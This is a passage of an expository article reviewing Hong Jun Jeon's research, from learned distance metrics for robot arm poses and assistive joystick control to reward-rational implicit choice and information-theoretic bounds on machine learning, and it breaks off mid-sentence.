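# Hong Jun Jeon: research from human-robot interaction to the information theory of machine learning

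## Research on robot arms at Berkeley and Stanford, 2018 to 2021

Hong Jun Jeon is a computer scientist whose research began with robot arms and moved to the information theory of machine learning. His earliest listed paper, from 2018, is joint work with Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Publications*, on his website, Jeon lists it as a finalist for the best student paper award at IROS, an annual robotics conference. He was presumably a student then, since he is the first author and the award is for work "authored primarily by a student" (IEEE RAS, *IROS 2018 Award Recipients Announced*). By July 2020 he was at Stanford, publishing on assistive robots with Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh. That year he was also joint first author, with Smitha Milli, of a paper with Dragan on human behaviour as evidence of what people want from a robot. He finished a Stanford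 doctorate in 2025, with Benjamin Van Roy as primary adviser and Sadigh as co-adviser, according to the signature page of his dissertation, *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2025). Van Roy, in *Students*, lists Jeon's next post as Tesla.

Dragan ran Berkeley's InterACT Lab. Her professional biography, *Anca Dragan*, says the lab's algorithms account for the people who work with a robot or depend on it, as well as the robot's task. Much of robotics concerns a machine doing its job in isolation.

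A trajectory is the sequence of positions or states a robot passes through while carrying out a task. A reward function is a rule that scores each trajectory by how good it is. For a robot carrying coffee, the score might drop for each second of delay and drop much more for each degree the cup tilts. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, but they tend to leave out things people care about or give them the wrong weight. Reward learning instead infers the reward function from what people do or say.

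People are inconsistent, so the inference needs some assumption about how their choices relate to the reward. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model. Given a choice set, the options a person is taken to have chosen from, the model puts the probability of picking option o at

P(o) = exp(β·R(o)) / Σ exp(β·R(o′))

where R is the reward and the sum runs over the whole choice set. The number β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. Suppose one of two options is better by a single unit of reward: the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. An engineer who knows the reward can use the formula to predict choices. One who has only seen the choices can use it, with Bayes' rule, to work out which rewards would make them likely. Jeon used a version of it in both of his early papers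 on robot arms.

### Measuring the distance between two poses

In *Configuration Space Metrics*, Jeon and Dragan (2018) asked whether people judge the distance between a robot arm's poses the way planning software normally does. An arm that has to touch a point on a table can usually bend in many ways to reach it, so the software has to choose a final pose. Engineers treat a pose as a point q in configuration space, the set of all combinations of joint angles the arm can take, and planners commonly pick the pose nearest to the starting pose q_s. They normally use Euclidean distance, so the nearest pose is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes in joint angle.

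They replaced it with a more general formula for squared distance:

D = (q_s − q)ᵀ M (q_s − q)

The metric M is a table of numbers with one row and one column per joint. It has to be symmetric and positive definite, which guarantees that D is positive for every movement. If M has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, D is the Euclidean measure again.

The diagonal entries set the penalty for moving each joint. Raising the elbow's entry far above the others makes the nearest pose one in which the elbow hardly moves, while lowering it makes the elbow move more than the other joints. The off-diagonal entries make the penalty for moving one joint depend on how another moves. A positive entry lowers the penalty for turning two joints in opposite directions, and a negative one lowers it for turning them the same way. For example, if M has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 linking elbow and shoulder,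 turning only the elbow by one unit gives a penalty of 1. Also turning the shoulder back by half a unit reduces the penalty to 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, so the arm has moved more but counts as closer to its original pose. This can match human judgment, because an arm whose shoulder compensates for the bend in its elbow often looks more like the original pose than an arm whose shoulder stayed put.

Jeon and Dragan first worked with a three-joint arm in a plane, because its configuration space can be drawn, with the poses that reach a given point forming a curve. They separated contraction tasks, in which the hand starts too far out and must come in towards the base, from expansion tasks, in which it must reach outwards. The choice of M often mattered a great deal in contraction tasks, whereas giving a joint a low weight barely changed the chosen pose in expansion tasks. Some choices also caused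 trouble in contraction tasks. If M gives the shoulder a very high weight, for instance, two poses at opposite ends of the curve can be equally near the starting pose, so that two almost identical starting poses lead to completely different final ones.

To find the M that matches human judgement, they ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 23 people answered 36 questions about the three-joint arm, 18 on contractions and 18 on expansions. Each question showed a starting pose, a red dot for the target and four possible final poses. Participants picked the pose that looked most natural, the one most visually similar to the start, the one closest to the start, and the one that best matched how they would expect the robot to move. In the second, 20 people answered 36 questions of the same kind about a seven-joint Jaco arm reaching into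 a bookshelf or bringing a book back.

Jeon and Dragan fitted M using the Boltzmann choice model, with minus the squared distance as the reward. For any candidate M, the model predicts the share of votes for each of the four poses. They searched for the M whose predictions were closest to the actual shares, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. They held the overall size of M fixed because doubling every entry has the same effect as doubling β.

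The mismatch for each question and kind of task, first with Euclidean distance and then with the learned metric, was as follows.

| Question | 3 joints, contraction | 3 joints, expansion | 7 joints, contraction | 7 joints, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 8.53 → 2.09 | 3.84 → 1.90 | 5.08 → 3.55 | 11.26 → 2.22 |
| Visual similarity | 12.03 → 2.52 | 2.67 → 1.66 | 4.73 → 2.65 | 12.06 → 2.76 |
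| Closeness | 13.22 → 2.14 | 2.70 → 1.97 | 5.61 → 2.79 | 11.56 → 2.43 |
| Predictability | 6.77 → 1.59 | 2.32 → 1.67 | 4.89 → 2.93 | 11.50 → 3.22 |

For three-joint contractions, the four questions produced nearly the same metric, which gave elbow movement a high weight and had a very strong positive link (about 0.99) between shoulder and wrist. The researchers had expected the shoulder to have the high weight, because moving it moves everything beyond it, and neighbouring joints to have the strongest links.

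Euclidean distance did worse when the three-joint arm pulled in and when the seven-joint arm reached out. Jeon and Dragan report this reversal without explaining it, but the geometry of the arms suggests a reason. Euclidean distance can only go badly wrong where the arm has many ways to finish the task and people clearly prefer one of them. A three-joint arm in a plane has to straighten almost fully to reach a distant point, so few poses are possible and most metrics choose nearly the same one. A nearby point allows more poses, and the Euclidean choice tends to be cramped. A seven-joint arm in three dimensions has many possible poses even at a far reach, since fixing the position of the hand uses up three degrees of freedom and leaves four. The metric learned for reaching into the bookshelf put only a small penalty on rolling the wrist over, as people do when they reach for things, while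 Euclidean distance penalizes that roll like any other movement and led to stiffer poses. Geometry may not fully explain the reversal, because the second survey also had a new sample of answers and a story about books.

The seven-joint metric has no off-diagonal entries. Jeon and Dragan dropped them after finding that a fixed link between joints stops making sense on such an arm. From one starting pose, a positive link between shoulder and elbow gave a natural-looking bend. With the shoulder turned half a circle, the mirror-image pose needed a negative link. With a quarter turn, the two joints rotated about perpendicular axes, so linking them only moved the arm somewhere odd. No single M can be right for all three starting poses. In seven-joint contractions, movement of the shoulder was penalized heavily, as they had first expected, so the heavy penalty on the elbow is less universal than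 their summary suggests.

The paper describes no held-out test, meaning a check of the learned metric on answers that were not used to fit it. The search could have returned a scaled Euclidean distance, so the learned metric was almost certain to score better than Euclidean distance on the answers used for fitting. Overfitting probably does not explain the large gaps. Eighteen questions with four answers each supply 54 independent vote shares, the three-joint metric has only five free numbers once its size is fixed, and it is hard to get from 13.22 to 2.14 by fitting noise with five numbers. Overfitting could more easily explain the drop from 2.32 to 1.67 and the detailed entries of the expansion metrics, which differ from question to question. The poor Euclidean scores need no held-out test because nothing was fitted to get them.

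A metric can rank the poses correctly and still score badly if it predicts people's choices with too much certainty. A fair comparison would have used the best β for Euclidean distance, but Jeon and Dragan describe no such adjustment. They also give no score for blind guessing, which would assign a quarter of the votes to each pose. Some of the gap in scores may therefore come from how noisy people's choices are rather than from which poses they find close.

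### Steering seven joints with a joystick

After the 2018 surveys, in which people judged pictures, Jeon worked at Stanford with Sadigh and Losey on robot arms that people steer themselves, for help with eating. Stanford ILIAD's *People*, the staff page of Sadigh's lab, lists Losey as a postdoctoral researcher in 2019 and 2020. Nearly a million American adults with physical disabilities need help eating. A robot arm on a wheelchair could give some of them their independence back, but the arm has six or seven joints and a joystick has only two axes. Users of existing arms therefore press a button to switch between modes, so that the joystick moves the hand horizontally in one mode and tilts it in another. Cutting a piece of tofu can take half a dozen switches.

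Researchers already had two partial remedies. In shared autonomy, the robot predicts which object the person is reaching for and helps move the arm to it, but the help ends once the arm arrives. With latent actions, the robot learns a small set of useful movements from demonstrations, such as stabbing or scooping, and assigns them to the joystick axes, but a shaky hand still pushes the fork off target. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) combined the two approaches.

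In their method, someone first guides the arm through the tasks by hand. A neural network learns to compress each recorded movement into as many numbers as the joystick has axes, and its second half, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the full movement from those numbers. In use, the joystick supplies the compressed numbers z, and the decoder φ(z, s, b) expands them into a movement of all the joints. The decoder also takes in the arm's current state s and, as the new part of the method, the robot's belief b, which is a probability for each possible goal. While the probabilities are spread over several plates, pushing the stick chooses between plates. Once nearly all the probability is on the tofu, the same push can tilt the fork for cutting.

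The robot then blends the person's decoded action a_h with an action of its own, a_r:

a = (1 − α)·a_h + α·a_r, where a_r = Σ b(g)·(g − s)

The number α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. The robot's own action pulls the arm towards each goal g in proportion to that goal's probability, so the arm heads for the middle of the plates when they are all equally likely and for a single plate when that one is almost certain. After each step, the robot updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, treating the person's push on the stick as evidence of where they want to go.

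Jeon and colleagues prove a bound on how closely this brings the arm to the true goal g*. Let ‖e‖ be the remaining distance to it, σ_h a limit on the size of the decoded human action, and σ_r the distance to the farthest of the other goals. With α at one half, the error shrinks whenever

b(g*)·‖e‖ > σ_h + (1 − b(g*))·σ_r

When the robot gives the true goal a low probability, the right-hand side is large and the guarantee is weak. As b(g*) approaches 1, the condition reduces to ‖e‖ > σ_h. The arm then closes in to a distance set by the strength of the joystick commands, and the person does the fine work from there. The guarantee covers the worst case, since the derivation allows for a person who always pushes the wrong way.

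The same pull can become a trap. Suppose someone heads for the chips and then decides on the salsa. By then the robot has put most of its probability on the chips, its own action holds the arm there, and the decoder has turned the joystick over to fine manipulation, so perhaps no direction of the stick leads away any more. To prevent this, Jeon and colleagues changed what the decoder learns. For each state and belief they compute p(g), the share of joystick inputs that move the arm towards goal g, and they train the network to minimise

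L = ‖e_a‖² + λ·Σ p(g) log p(g)

The first term is the error in reproducing the demonstrated movements. The second is the negative Shannon entropy of p, which is lowest when the inputs are spread evenly over the goals, so that each goal has a stick direction that leads to it. A larger λ keeps more goals within reach but makes the arm follow the demonstrations somewhat less closely.

They tested this on simulated people choosing between two coffee cups and between ways of grasping them. The simulated person followed the Boltzmann choice model, where the reward was the negative squared distance to the desired final pose and β represented skill with the joystick. On a real seven-joint arm under simulated control, latent actions without assistance took 45% longer than the combined method at β = 75 and 30% longer at β = 1000, so assistance helped less skilled users more. In other runs, the simulated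 person moved toward the wrong cup for three, six or nine steps before switching. Without the entropy term, switching later made it harder to get away from the first cup, but with the term the person could still redirect the arm.

Ten Stanford students, all able-bodied and with an average age of 23.5, then used the real arm with a two-axis joystick. They cut off and picked up a slice of tofu, and they stabbed a marshmallow, scooped it through icing and dipped it in rice. The decoder had learned from 20 minutes of demonstrations. Each student used ordinary joystick control of the fork and latent actions, each with and without shared autonomy, in varying order. Goal error was much lower with shared autonomy (F(1,18) = 29.9, p < .001). With latent actions and shared autonomy together, students also took less total time and spent less time idle than in each of the other three conditions (p <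 .05).

The goal-error result is less informative than its F value suggests. Jeon and colleagues measured the distance to the closest plate, whichever plate the student had in mind, and shared autonomy pulls the arm towards plates. A robot that took every student to the wrong plate would still have scored well. The time savings are better evidence, because nothing in the method guarantees them. The claim that latent actions help with fine manipulation is supported by a plot of the fork's orientation in the marshmallow task. Students turned the fork to scoop when using latent actions, but kept it in a stabbing position throughout when using ordinary control plus assistance. The benefit is plausible, but the paper reports no statistical test of it. None of the four conditions isolated the entropy term, so the evidence that people can change their minds comes only from simulated people. Jeon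 and colleagues note that disabled users would probably give noisier joystick input than these students, and that daily practice with one kind of control could bias the comparison in its favour.

### Two users with disabilities

A year later, *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) combined this work with two papers from the same group that Jeon did not co-author. One had introduced the learned latent actions. The other addressed the arbitrary link between stick directions and movements, which leads one person to expect "right" to mean cut and another to expect stab. The researchers asked each user which direction they would use for a few sample movements, then filled in the rest by assuming, for example, that reversing the stick should reverse the motion.

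The new experiment was a case study with two men, aged 28 and 42, who need assistance when eating and had three and two years' experience with assistive arms, respectively. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they controlled the Stanford robot from home with a virtual joystick, watching it through two live cameras. Losey and colleagues compared the combined method with direct control of the fork, which they set up with the men's help to resemble what the men used every day. Each man took more than five minutes on the marshmallow task with direct control but less than two with the combined method, which also kept the fork closer to the food. One of them found the joystick directions confusing at first, but said that "after using it for a minute or two it was really, really intuitive".

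Familiarity should have favoured direct control, so the size of the difference is more impressive than it would be among students. The two men also took the conditions in opposite orders, so practice alone does not explain it. But the study had only two participants, and Losey and colleagues warn that video delay and the difficulty of judging depth on a screen may have affected the results. These problems could well have hindered direct control more, because the user has to place the fork precisely without help, while the other method guides it to the plate. The study had no condition with shared autonomy alone, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the latent actions. The method also covers only the kinds of movement in its demonstrations. For a new task, the user has to go back to direct control, record some examples and retrain the decoder. Losey and colleagues leave open how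 many examples are enough and how to keep new movements from overwriting the old ones.

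## Reward-rational implicit choice, 2020

The surveys about poses and the joystick experiments each needed their own version of the Boltzmann choice model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one model for many kinds of human behaviour, from giving a demonstration to pressing the off button.

Milli, Jeon's joint first author, was at Berkeley with Dragan. Jeon's affiliation was already Stanford when the paper first appeared in February 2020, five months before his first paper with Losey and Sadigh. The project may have begun before he moved, since he had published with Dragan in 2018 and the acknowledgments include thanks to her lab, but this is a guess because the paper gives no start date. The three don't explain who did what, but one part draws directly on Milli's earlier research, since she co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the "proxy rewards"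 described below.

The reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, first wondered whether the work was much more than a literature review, according to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020). After the authors replied, the reviewers agreed that it made existing methods easier to compare and that one new idea, meta-choice, was useful.

### One model for many kinds of feedback

A reward function scores trajectories, and a sentence or a button press is not a trajectory. The formalism therefore adds a grounding function ψ, a rule that translates each option in the choice set into robot trajectories. The Boltzmann choice model then gives the probability of choice c under reward function r:

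P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

If an option translates into several possible trajectories, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The robot starts with a prior P(r) over reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r)·P(r) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As β grows without limit, the update becomes a filter that keeps only the reward functions under which the person's choice was at least as good as every alternative.

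To apply the model to a new kind of behaviour, a researcher has to name the choice set and the grounding function. Jeon and colleagues did this for the main kinds in earlier research:

| Feedback | Choice set | What a choice translates into |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The chosen trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The demonstrated trajectory |
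| Correction | Every push that would change the arm's pose | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly through the new pose |
| Off button | Pressing it or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or carrying on as planned |
| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories that fit the instruction, equally likely |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function a designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |
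| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected |
| Initial state | Every state the robot might have found the world in | All past human behaviour that could have led there, equally likely |

Earlier papers had not spelled out how to learn a reward function from the off button, which had seemed a very sparse signal. Suppose β = 1 and stopping is worth 0. Continuing is worth −2 if the robot is about to break something and +1 if it is doing its job, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. A person presses "off" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, if they see trouble coming, and 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, if they see the robot doing its job. A press therefore raises the probability of trouble to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), about 77%. Not pressing is also a choice, and it lowers that probability to about 14%. Because the update concerns the reward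 function, the robot can avoid the same trouble next time.

When the feedback is language, the choice set prevents an overly literal reading. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The model compares the instruction with others the person could have given, so it favours reward functions that explain why they gave this one. Linguists and psychologists call this pragmatic reasoning, and the formula matches a standard model of it called rational speech acts.

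Three of the earlier methods fit the framework only after changes. The original off-button model was a one-shot game in which the robot had a single possible action, and Jeon and colleagues extended it to whole trajectories. They also reinterpreted reward and punishment. A simple learning algorithm treats "+1" and "−1" as the reward itself, but experiments had shown that people praise or scold a robot relative to what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat praise as a choice of the robot's trajectory over the expected one. This is more realistic, but it requires the robot to guess what the person expected.

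They also changed the method for learning from the initial state, such as inferring from an untrodden carpet that people have been avoiding it. The original method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state, whereas the new version averages the rewards of those histories before computing a probability. If an untrodden carpet has two possible histories, worth 4 and −4, and a trodden one has two worth 0 each, then with β = 1, adding up Boltzmann probabilities makes the untrodden carpet 96% likely. Averaging gives both states a reward of 0 and makes them equally likely. The original seems better here, because people would hardly ever have chosen the history worth −4.

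On his web page *Developing Coherent Frameworks for Machine Learning*, Jeon describes the paper as a Bayesian framework for learning from "all such modalities". The paper makes the narrower prediction that the formalism will cover many types of feedback, but not all.

### Why a Boltzmann model?

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model with an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people "satisfice": they settle for an option that is good enough. They represent such a person as someone whose average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount ε. Many probability distributions over the choice set meet that condition. They take the one with the highest Shannon entropy, which builds in no further assumptions about the person. Maximizing −Σ p(c) log p(c) under the condition on average reward gives

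log p(c) = β·r(ψ(c)) + constant

which is the Boltzmann model, with β as the multiplier that enforces the condition. A smaller shortfall means a larger β. For two options one unit of reward apart, a shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.5 to a coin toss, with β = 0. Anyone who does worse than that has a negative β and tends to pick the worse option.

"Reward-rational implicit choice" concludes that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which goes too far. Simon's satisficer accepts any option above a threshold. Applying maximum entropy to that rule would give every acceptable option the same probability and the rest none, which is not a Boltzmann distribution. The derivation also gives no reason to keep β fixed when the choice set changes. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0 falls short of the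 best option by 0.27 on average. With a hundred options worth 0, the shortfall is 0.97. A β that fits someone's comparisons may therefore be a poor fit for their demonstrations, which are chosen from many more options.

The model also has support from several sets of axioms that single it out, which *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reviews. One of the axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding a third option leave the relative odds of the first two unchanged. This is doubtful when options resemble each other. If a person is equally likely to demonstrate a left-hand or a right-hand route, adding a near-copy of the left-hand route should mostly split that route's share, but the Boltzmann model gives each of the three a third. This problem arises constantly with demonstrations, because most trajectories have countless near-copies. The paper also points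 out that only the product of β and the scale of the rewards can be inferred from choices, so a value such as β = 1 is meaningless until that scale is fixed.

### Asking for feedback, and learning from its type

Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying the likelihoods, each with its own β. They tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A hand-written proxy reward gave the right motion in two training scenes, but many of the reward functions consistent with it failed in two new scenes. Once they added one improved trajectory and one comparison as feedback, every remaining reward function gave the best motion in all four scenes.

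A shared model also lets the robot choose which type of feedback to request. It can estimate the mutual information between the reward function and the person's answer, which is how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward on average, and request the type with the highest value. Reviewers had raised the burden of giving feedback, and one wrote in the reviews published by NeurIPS that the final version should "definitely address" it. The paper says the robot could subtract a penalty for burdens such as human time, but its experiments do not include one. Jeon returned to expensive human feedback in later work.

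The experiment on active selection used eight gridworlds (simple maps of coloured squares), four for learning and four for testing. The true reward depended on the colours of the squares the robot crossed. The program asked ten questions in each run, and Jeon and colleagues chose each question by how far it would shrink the set of possible reward functions. They averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone.

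The selection rule somewhat favoured demonstrations, because it scored them by the expected number of candidates left and scored comparisons by the worst case. This bias cannot explain the whole pattern, since even when demonstrations were the only type available, progress was fast at first and then levelled off. The simulated person never made a mistake, which is a more serious limitation.

When a person can give several types of feedback, the type they choose is also evidence about their reward function. Jeon and colleagues call this choice of type a meta-choice. For example, a person who turns the robot off when they could have corrected it has passed up every available correction. In the model, the person first picks a type of feedback according to the average reward it would lead to, then picks an option within that type. The first stage has its own rationality coefficient, β₀.

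They tested the idea in a gridworld with lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout every correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was best. A robot that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, which showed that reaching the goal was worth the trouble. Using this extra evidence lowered regret on new maps, and lowered it further when β₀ was higher.

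The assumption did harm when the person picked the type of feedback at random, because the robot treated the choice as informative and its regret rose. The harm was much smaller when the person had at least a moderate β₀ and the robot only had the wrong value for it. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose types badly. Effort is an obvious reason why people might, since pressing a button is easier than pushing a heavy arm. The paper mentions effort as a possible extension but does not model it.

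In their Broader Impact statement, the three authors relate the work to AI alignment. They argue that agents such as home robots, self-driving cars and recommender systems should stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning from different kinds of feedback, rather than rely on a fixed reward function. They also describe three risks. Adapting to users takes control away from designers, which may be fine for a home robot but not for a car that needs firm safety limits. Most systems affect several groups of people, and how to combine their preferences ethically remains an open problem. If the robot's model of people is wrong, the robot could learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

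### Wrong choice sets and misjudged rationality

The off-button example illustrates that last risk. Silence lowers the probability of trouble to 14%, but if the person has left the room, it should change nothing, because they had no choice to make. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

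They simulated demonstrations in four gridworlds, with 24 random pairs of true and assumed choice sets for each of five classes of error. They measured regret against a robot that knew the true choice set. Median regret was zero in every class. When both sets contained the best option, mean regret was also close to zero, at 0.04 if the robot assumed too few options and −0.04 if it assumed too many. These means are equal and opposite because swapping the true and assumed sets turns any loss into an equal gain.

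Problems arose when the robot wrongly assumed the person had the best option. Mean regret was 0.228 when the robot's set included all the person's options plus some extras, and 2.059 when each set contained options missing from the other. In the second case, a person with only two bad routes might take the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set contains that route and several better ones, but not the worse one, the person appears to have picked the worst route available, and the robot infers that they like lava. The 2.059 figure is imprecise because a few extreme cases account for much of it (the standard deviation was 6.4).

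Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, which makes the worst class of error less likely. This can still cause errors, as in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was to assume too many options. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered others, which gave a regret of 0.666. Large sets are also hard to compute with. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that several of the 2020 models, including the one for demonstrations, cannot generally be applied directly because they need a huge or even infinite choice set.

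The robot can misjudge β too. At β = 5, a single press of the off button in the earlier example would raise the robot's estimate of the probability of trouble to 99%, even if the person had pressed it at random. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, including Dragan, found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. A high β makes the robot treat mistakes as strong evidence, while a low one makes it slow to commit.

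Estimating β from a little calibration data helped even when simulated people were short-sighted rather than just noisy, but not when they were too optimistic about the results of their actions. Seven volunteers then gave comparisons, as well as demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations, especially when the robot chose what to ask. However, calibration required knowing which reward function people were pursuing, which is usually unknown outside an experiment.

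Ghosal and colleagues also qualified the advice to begin with demonstrations. When β was low, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even with the same β for both, so the 2020 result holds only for fairly reliable people. A careless demonstrator can choose from many uninformative trajectories that a well-designed comparison leaves out.

### Combined feedback and language models

Multiplying likelihoods is simple in theory, but early attempts to combine many types of feedback at scale used easier methods. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types in ten environments, trained a separate reward model on each type and averaged the predictions. The average matched the best single type for one simulated walking robot and did no better than a typical single type for another. These results are only weak evidence about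 the 2020 proposal, which calls for one reward function that explains all the feedback together.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *MAVRL*. They trained a neural network to approximate a single posterior from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly what the true reward function would produce, the joint method scored 95.3 in one gridworld, while averaging separate models scored 47.3. But on a simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, more than the 93.5 for all four types of feedback together.

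They also gave the method false assumptions about the simulated people. On two gridworlds, it kept at least 90% of its performance when the error concerned comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it assumed that demonstrations were more reliable than they were. So other feedback can make up for a misjudged β, but apparently not when the β for demonstrations is wrong. Each gridworld run included only one demonstration, which may have made that error unusually damaging, and all the feedback was synthetic.

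Baur and colleagues also replaced the 2020 model of the off button. In their model, a person becomes more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes accumulate, which seems closer to how exasperated people behave. The original two-option version is still used, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

The training of language models shows a deeper problem with treating human error as noise. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. In the 2020 formalism, these are ordinary comparisons, usually with the same β for everybody. With any fixed positive β, the answer that people choose more often must have the higher reward, so the model learns any mistake that most people make.

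Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, showed this with questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. In their training data, the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. The starting language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time, but only about 1.7% of the time after training with a fixed β, whichever value they tried. They then had another language model judge how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the likely ones. Accuracy rose to 67.6%.

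The gain depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The method beat the fixed-β version by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four where the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong and reverse its verdicts. A variable β lets the reward model discount particular choices, but the knowledge of which choices are mistaken has to come from outside the Boltzmann model.

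## Information theory and the Stanford doctorate, 2021 to 2025

In 2021 Jeon moved from robots that learn from people to the more general question of how much data a learner needs before it predicts well. His adviser, Van Roy, works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and seeing what follows. Van Roy describes in *Research* how he builds on information theory to understand the limits of data efficiency. Jeon writes in *Research* that he hopes the same tools can demystify the "alchemy" of machine learning. Their monograph, which shares its title with Jeon's dissertation, collects most of the results.

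Jeon and Van Roy assume a learner that does perfect Bayesian inference, however much computation that would take. They take this approach from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who worked out what was possible in communication before anyone had practical codes that achieved it.

### Why worst-case bounds were too loose

Most theory of machine learning gives guarantees that hold for any source of data. Such a guarantee has to cover the hardest source, so it can greatly overestimate how much data an easy one needs. Suppose the inputs are lists of 1,000 numbers, and the label depends only on the first number in one problem but on all of them in another. The first problem should need less data, but bounds based on VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is) are the same for both.

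The gap is especially wide for neural networks. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021) reviewed the existing bounds. Some grow with the number of parameters times the number of layers, which makes them useless for very wide networks, although wider networks often do better in practice. Others avoid any dependence on width by limiting the size of the weights, but they grow exponentially with depth. Jeon and colleagues suspected that worst-case analysis caused both problems, and proposed averaging over a prior on the possible data sources instead.

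Other researchers had also moved away from pure worst-case analysis. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained far better bounds for deep networks by taking the data into account. But their bounds contain quantities that have no formula outside simple cases, so a theorist cannot use them to predict how much data a new problem will need. Jeon and Van Roy wanted bounds they could work out on paper.

### Error equals information

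The framework measures predictions by log-loss. A forecaster who assigns probability p to the actual outcome has a loss of −ln p, which is 0.11 nats for a probability of 90% and 4.6 nats for a probability of 1%. A nat is about 1.44 bits. The expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Developers train most deep networks on this loss.

Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the process that generates the data, and H_t for what the learner has seen after t outcomes. Someone who knew θ would predict the next outcome Y with the distribution P\*. The ideal learner has to average over the values of θ that are still possible, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which gives a distribution P̂. Its average excess log-loss is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. This is also the mutual information between the next outcome and θ, given what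 the learner has already seen:

E[KL(P\* ‖ P̂)] = I(Y_{t+1}; θ | H_t)

The chain rule states that the information in a whole sequence is the sum of what each outcome adds to the ones before it. Provided that the inputs alone reveal nothing about θ, adding up T predictions gives I(H_T; θ), and the average error is

L_T = I(H_T; θ) / T

So the ideal learner incurs exactly one nat of error for each nat it learns about θ. Its total error equals the mutual information, which Jeon had used in 2020 to choose which feedback a robot should request.

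The simplest example is a single unknown mean. Nature draws θ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation is θ plus noise with variance 1. After t observations the learner's remaining variance is 1/(1 + t), so its next prediction has an expected error of ½ ln(1 + 1/(1 + t)). These terms telescope, and the average over T predictions is

L_T = ln(1 + T) / (2T)

At T = 100 this is about 0.023 nats. The error falls from 0.35 nats on the first prediction to 0.005 on the hundredth, so the early predictions raise the average. In total the learner has acquired 2.3 nats, or a little over three bits, of information about the mean.

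Jeon and Van Roy do not present this identity as new. The Gaussian case was well known, and a classical theorem gives the worst-case version, in which the error equals the same mutual information under the prior that maximizes it. The gain over worst-case theory therefore comes from the choice of prior, and information theory makes it possible to calculate that gain. They accept that a worst-case analysis over a carefully chosen set of data sources could probably match each of their results, but they find such sets hard to construct for neural networks.

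### When nobody can compute the information

If θ is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the learner can gain at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, of information about it, so its average error over 100 predictions is at most 0.069. The weights of a neural network are continuous, so specifying them exactly would take infinitely many digits. There is also no formula for their posterior.

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, offers a way round this. Imagine a rough copy of θ that is accurate enough for predictions made from it to cost at most ε more than predictions made from θ itself. Let H_ε be the smallest amount of information about θ that such a copy can carry. Then

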